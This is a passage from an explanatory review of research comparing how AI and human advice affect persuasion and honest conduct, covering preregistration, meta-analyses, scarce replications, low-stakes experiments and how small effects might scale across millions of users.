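Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Studies published this way are called Registered Reports. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology in which 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. The two kinds of study may differ in other ways, but a gap this wide is a reason to be cautious about a literature in which almost every prediction succeeds.

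Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Leib and colleagues had planned to generate their advice with GPT-2, and explained in the paper why they switched to GPT-J. When comparing AI and human influence, it is most useful to fix in advance the smallest difference that matters, the scoring rule, the exclusions, and the number of texts and how they will be chosen.

### What meta-analyses and replications have found

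*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective at changing people's intentions, but the difference in its effect on their behaviour was not significant. The paper appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is mainly evidence about earlier systems.

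*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only direct comparisons of language models with people. It covered seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 results. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

That interval rules out an average difference of even 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. But about three-quarters of the variation in results seemed to reflect real differences between studies rather than chance. An average near zero can combine experiments in which AI did better with others in which it did worse. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of the variation by considering the model, topic and conversation format together, but they warn that such an analysis of only 12 results may fit noise.

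Neither meta-analysis settles whether AI affects ethical conduct as people do. Only one of the 12 results in the second concerned behaviour, which was how people answered a quiz, and none concerned honesty or generosity. Its search for studies ended in May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that newer models outperformed every group of people they tested, so the average is probably out of date for live political conversation.

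There seems to be no meta-analysis of AI and human influence on honesty. Yasseri and colleagues conclude from the literature that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. This differs from finding no effect, because the direction of the effect appears to depend on the structure of the game, the AI's position in the group and the group's rules.

Direct replications by independent teams are also scarce. Deer and colleagues re-analysed the die-roll data but collected no new data, and the earlier experiment with pairs came from the same team. Ikeda's study in Japan, the closest to an independent repeat of the trolley experiment, did not reproduce the large effect in the bridge version.

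An independent team could repeat the die-roll experiment in two stages. The first would give new participants the same 80 texts, to test whether the original result was due to chance. The second would use new advice from other people and several current models, to test whether the result holds more widely. If only the first stage reproduced the result, the original finding would be sound but specific to its texts or to GPT-J.

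### From the experiment to ordinary life

The stakes in these experiments are low. In the die-roll experiment, reporting a 6 instead of a 1 was worth £2.50, and the researchers paid one participant in ten, so the lie earned 25 pence on average. Abeler and colleagues found that people lie about as much for large sums as for small ones, but their analysis did not look at people who had received advice. Someone deciding whether to falsify a tax return may examine a chatbot's advice more carefully, or may be more eager for an excuse.

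Participants also come from few places. All the studies that Hölbling and colleagues analysed used online panels, mostly in the United States. Karpus and colleagues found that people in Japan cooperated as much with machines as with humans, which shows that a result from one country may not hold in another.

Most experiments last a single session, which can make AI look more influential than it would be over time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports that the AI persuaders lost influence over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people about their political views again five to ten months after the conversation. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5.

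Companies replace models within months, often before a journal has published the experiment that used them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Findings about people, such as their tendency to cheat more when using a vague interface, should remain valid longer than findings about a model.

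An effect too small for an experiment to detect can still matter if millions of people use the same system. If talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who cheat from 20% to 21%, then 100 million users who each had one chance to cheat would cheat a million more times. An experiment would need more than 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change, and the studies of honesty had a few hundred at most. Their null results therefore cannot rule out harm on that scale.

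The multiplication can also mislead. A one-point effect in an experiment could easily come from a flaw in the design, such as excluding more participants from one group than from another, and multiplying it by 100 million would magnify the error. The total also depends on what the chatbot replaces, because it adds no cheating if users would otherwise have heard the same excuse from a friend.
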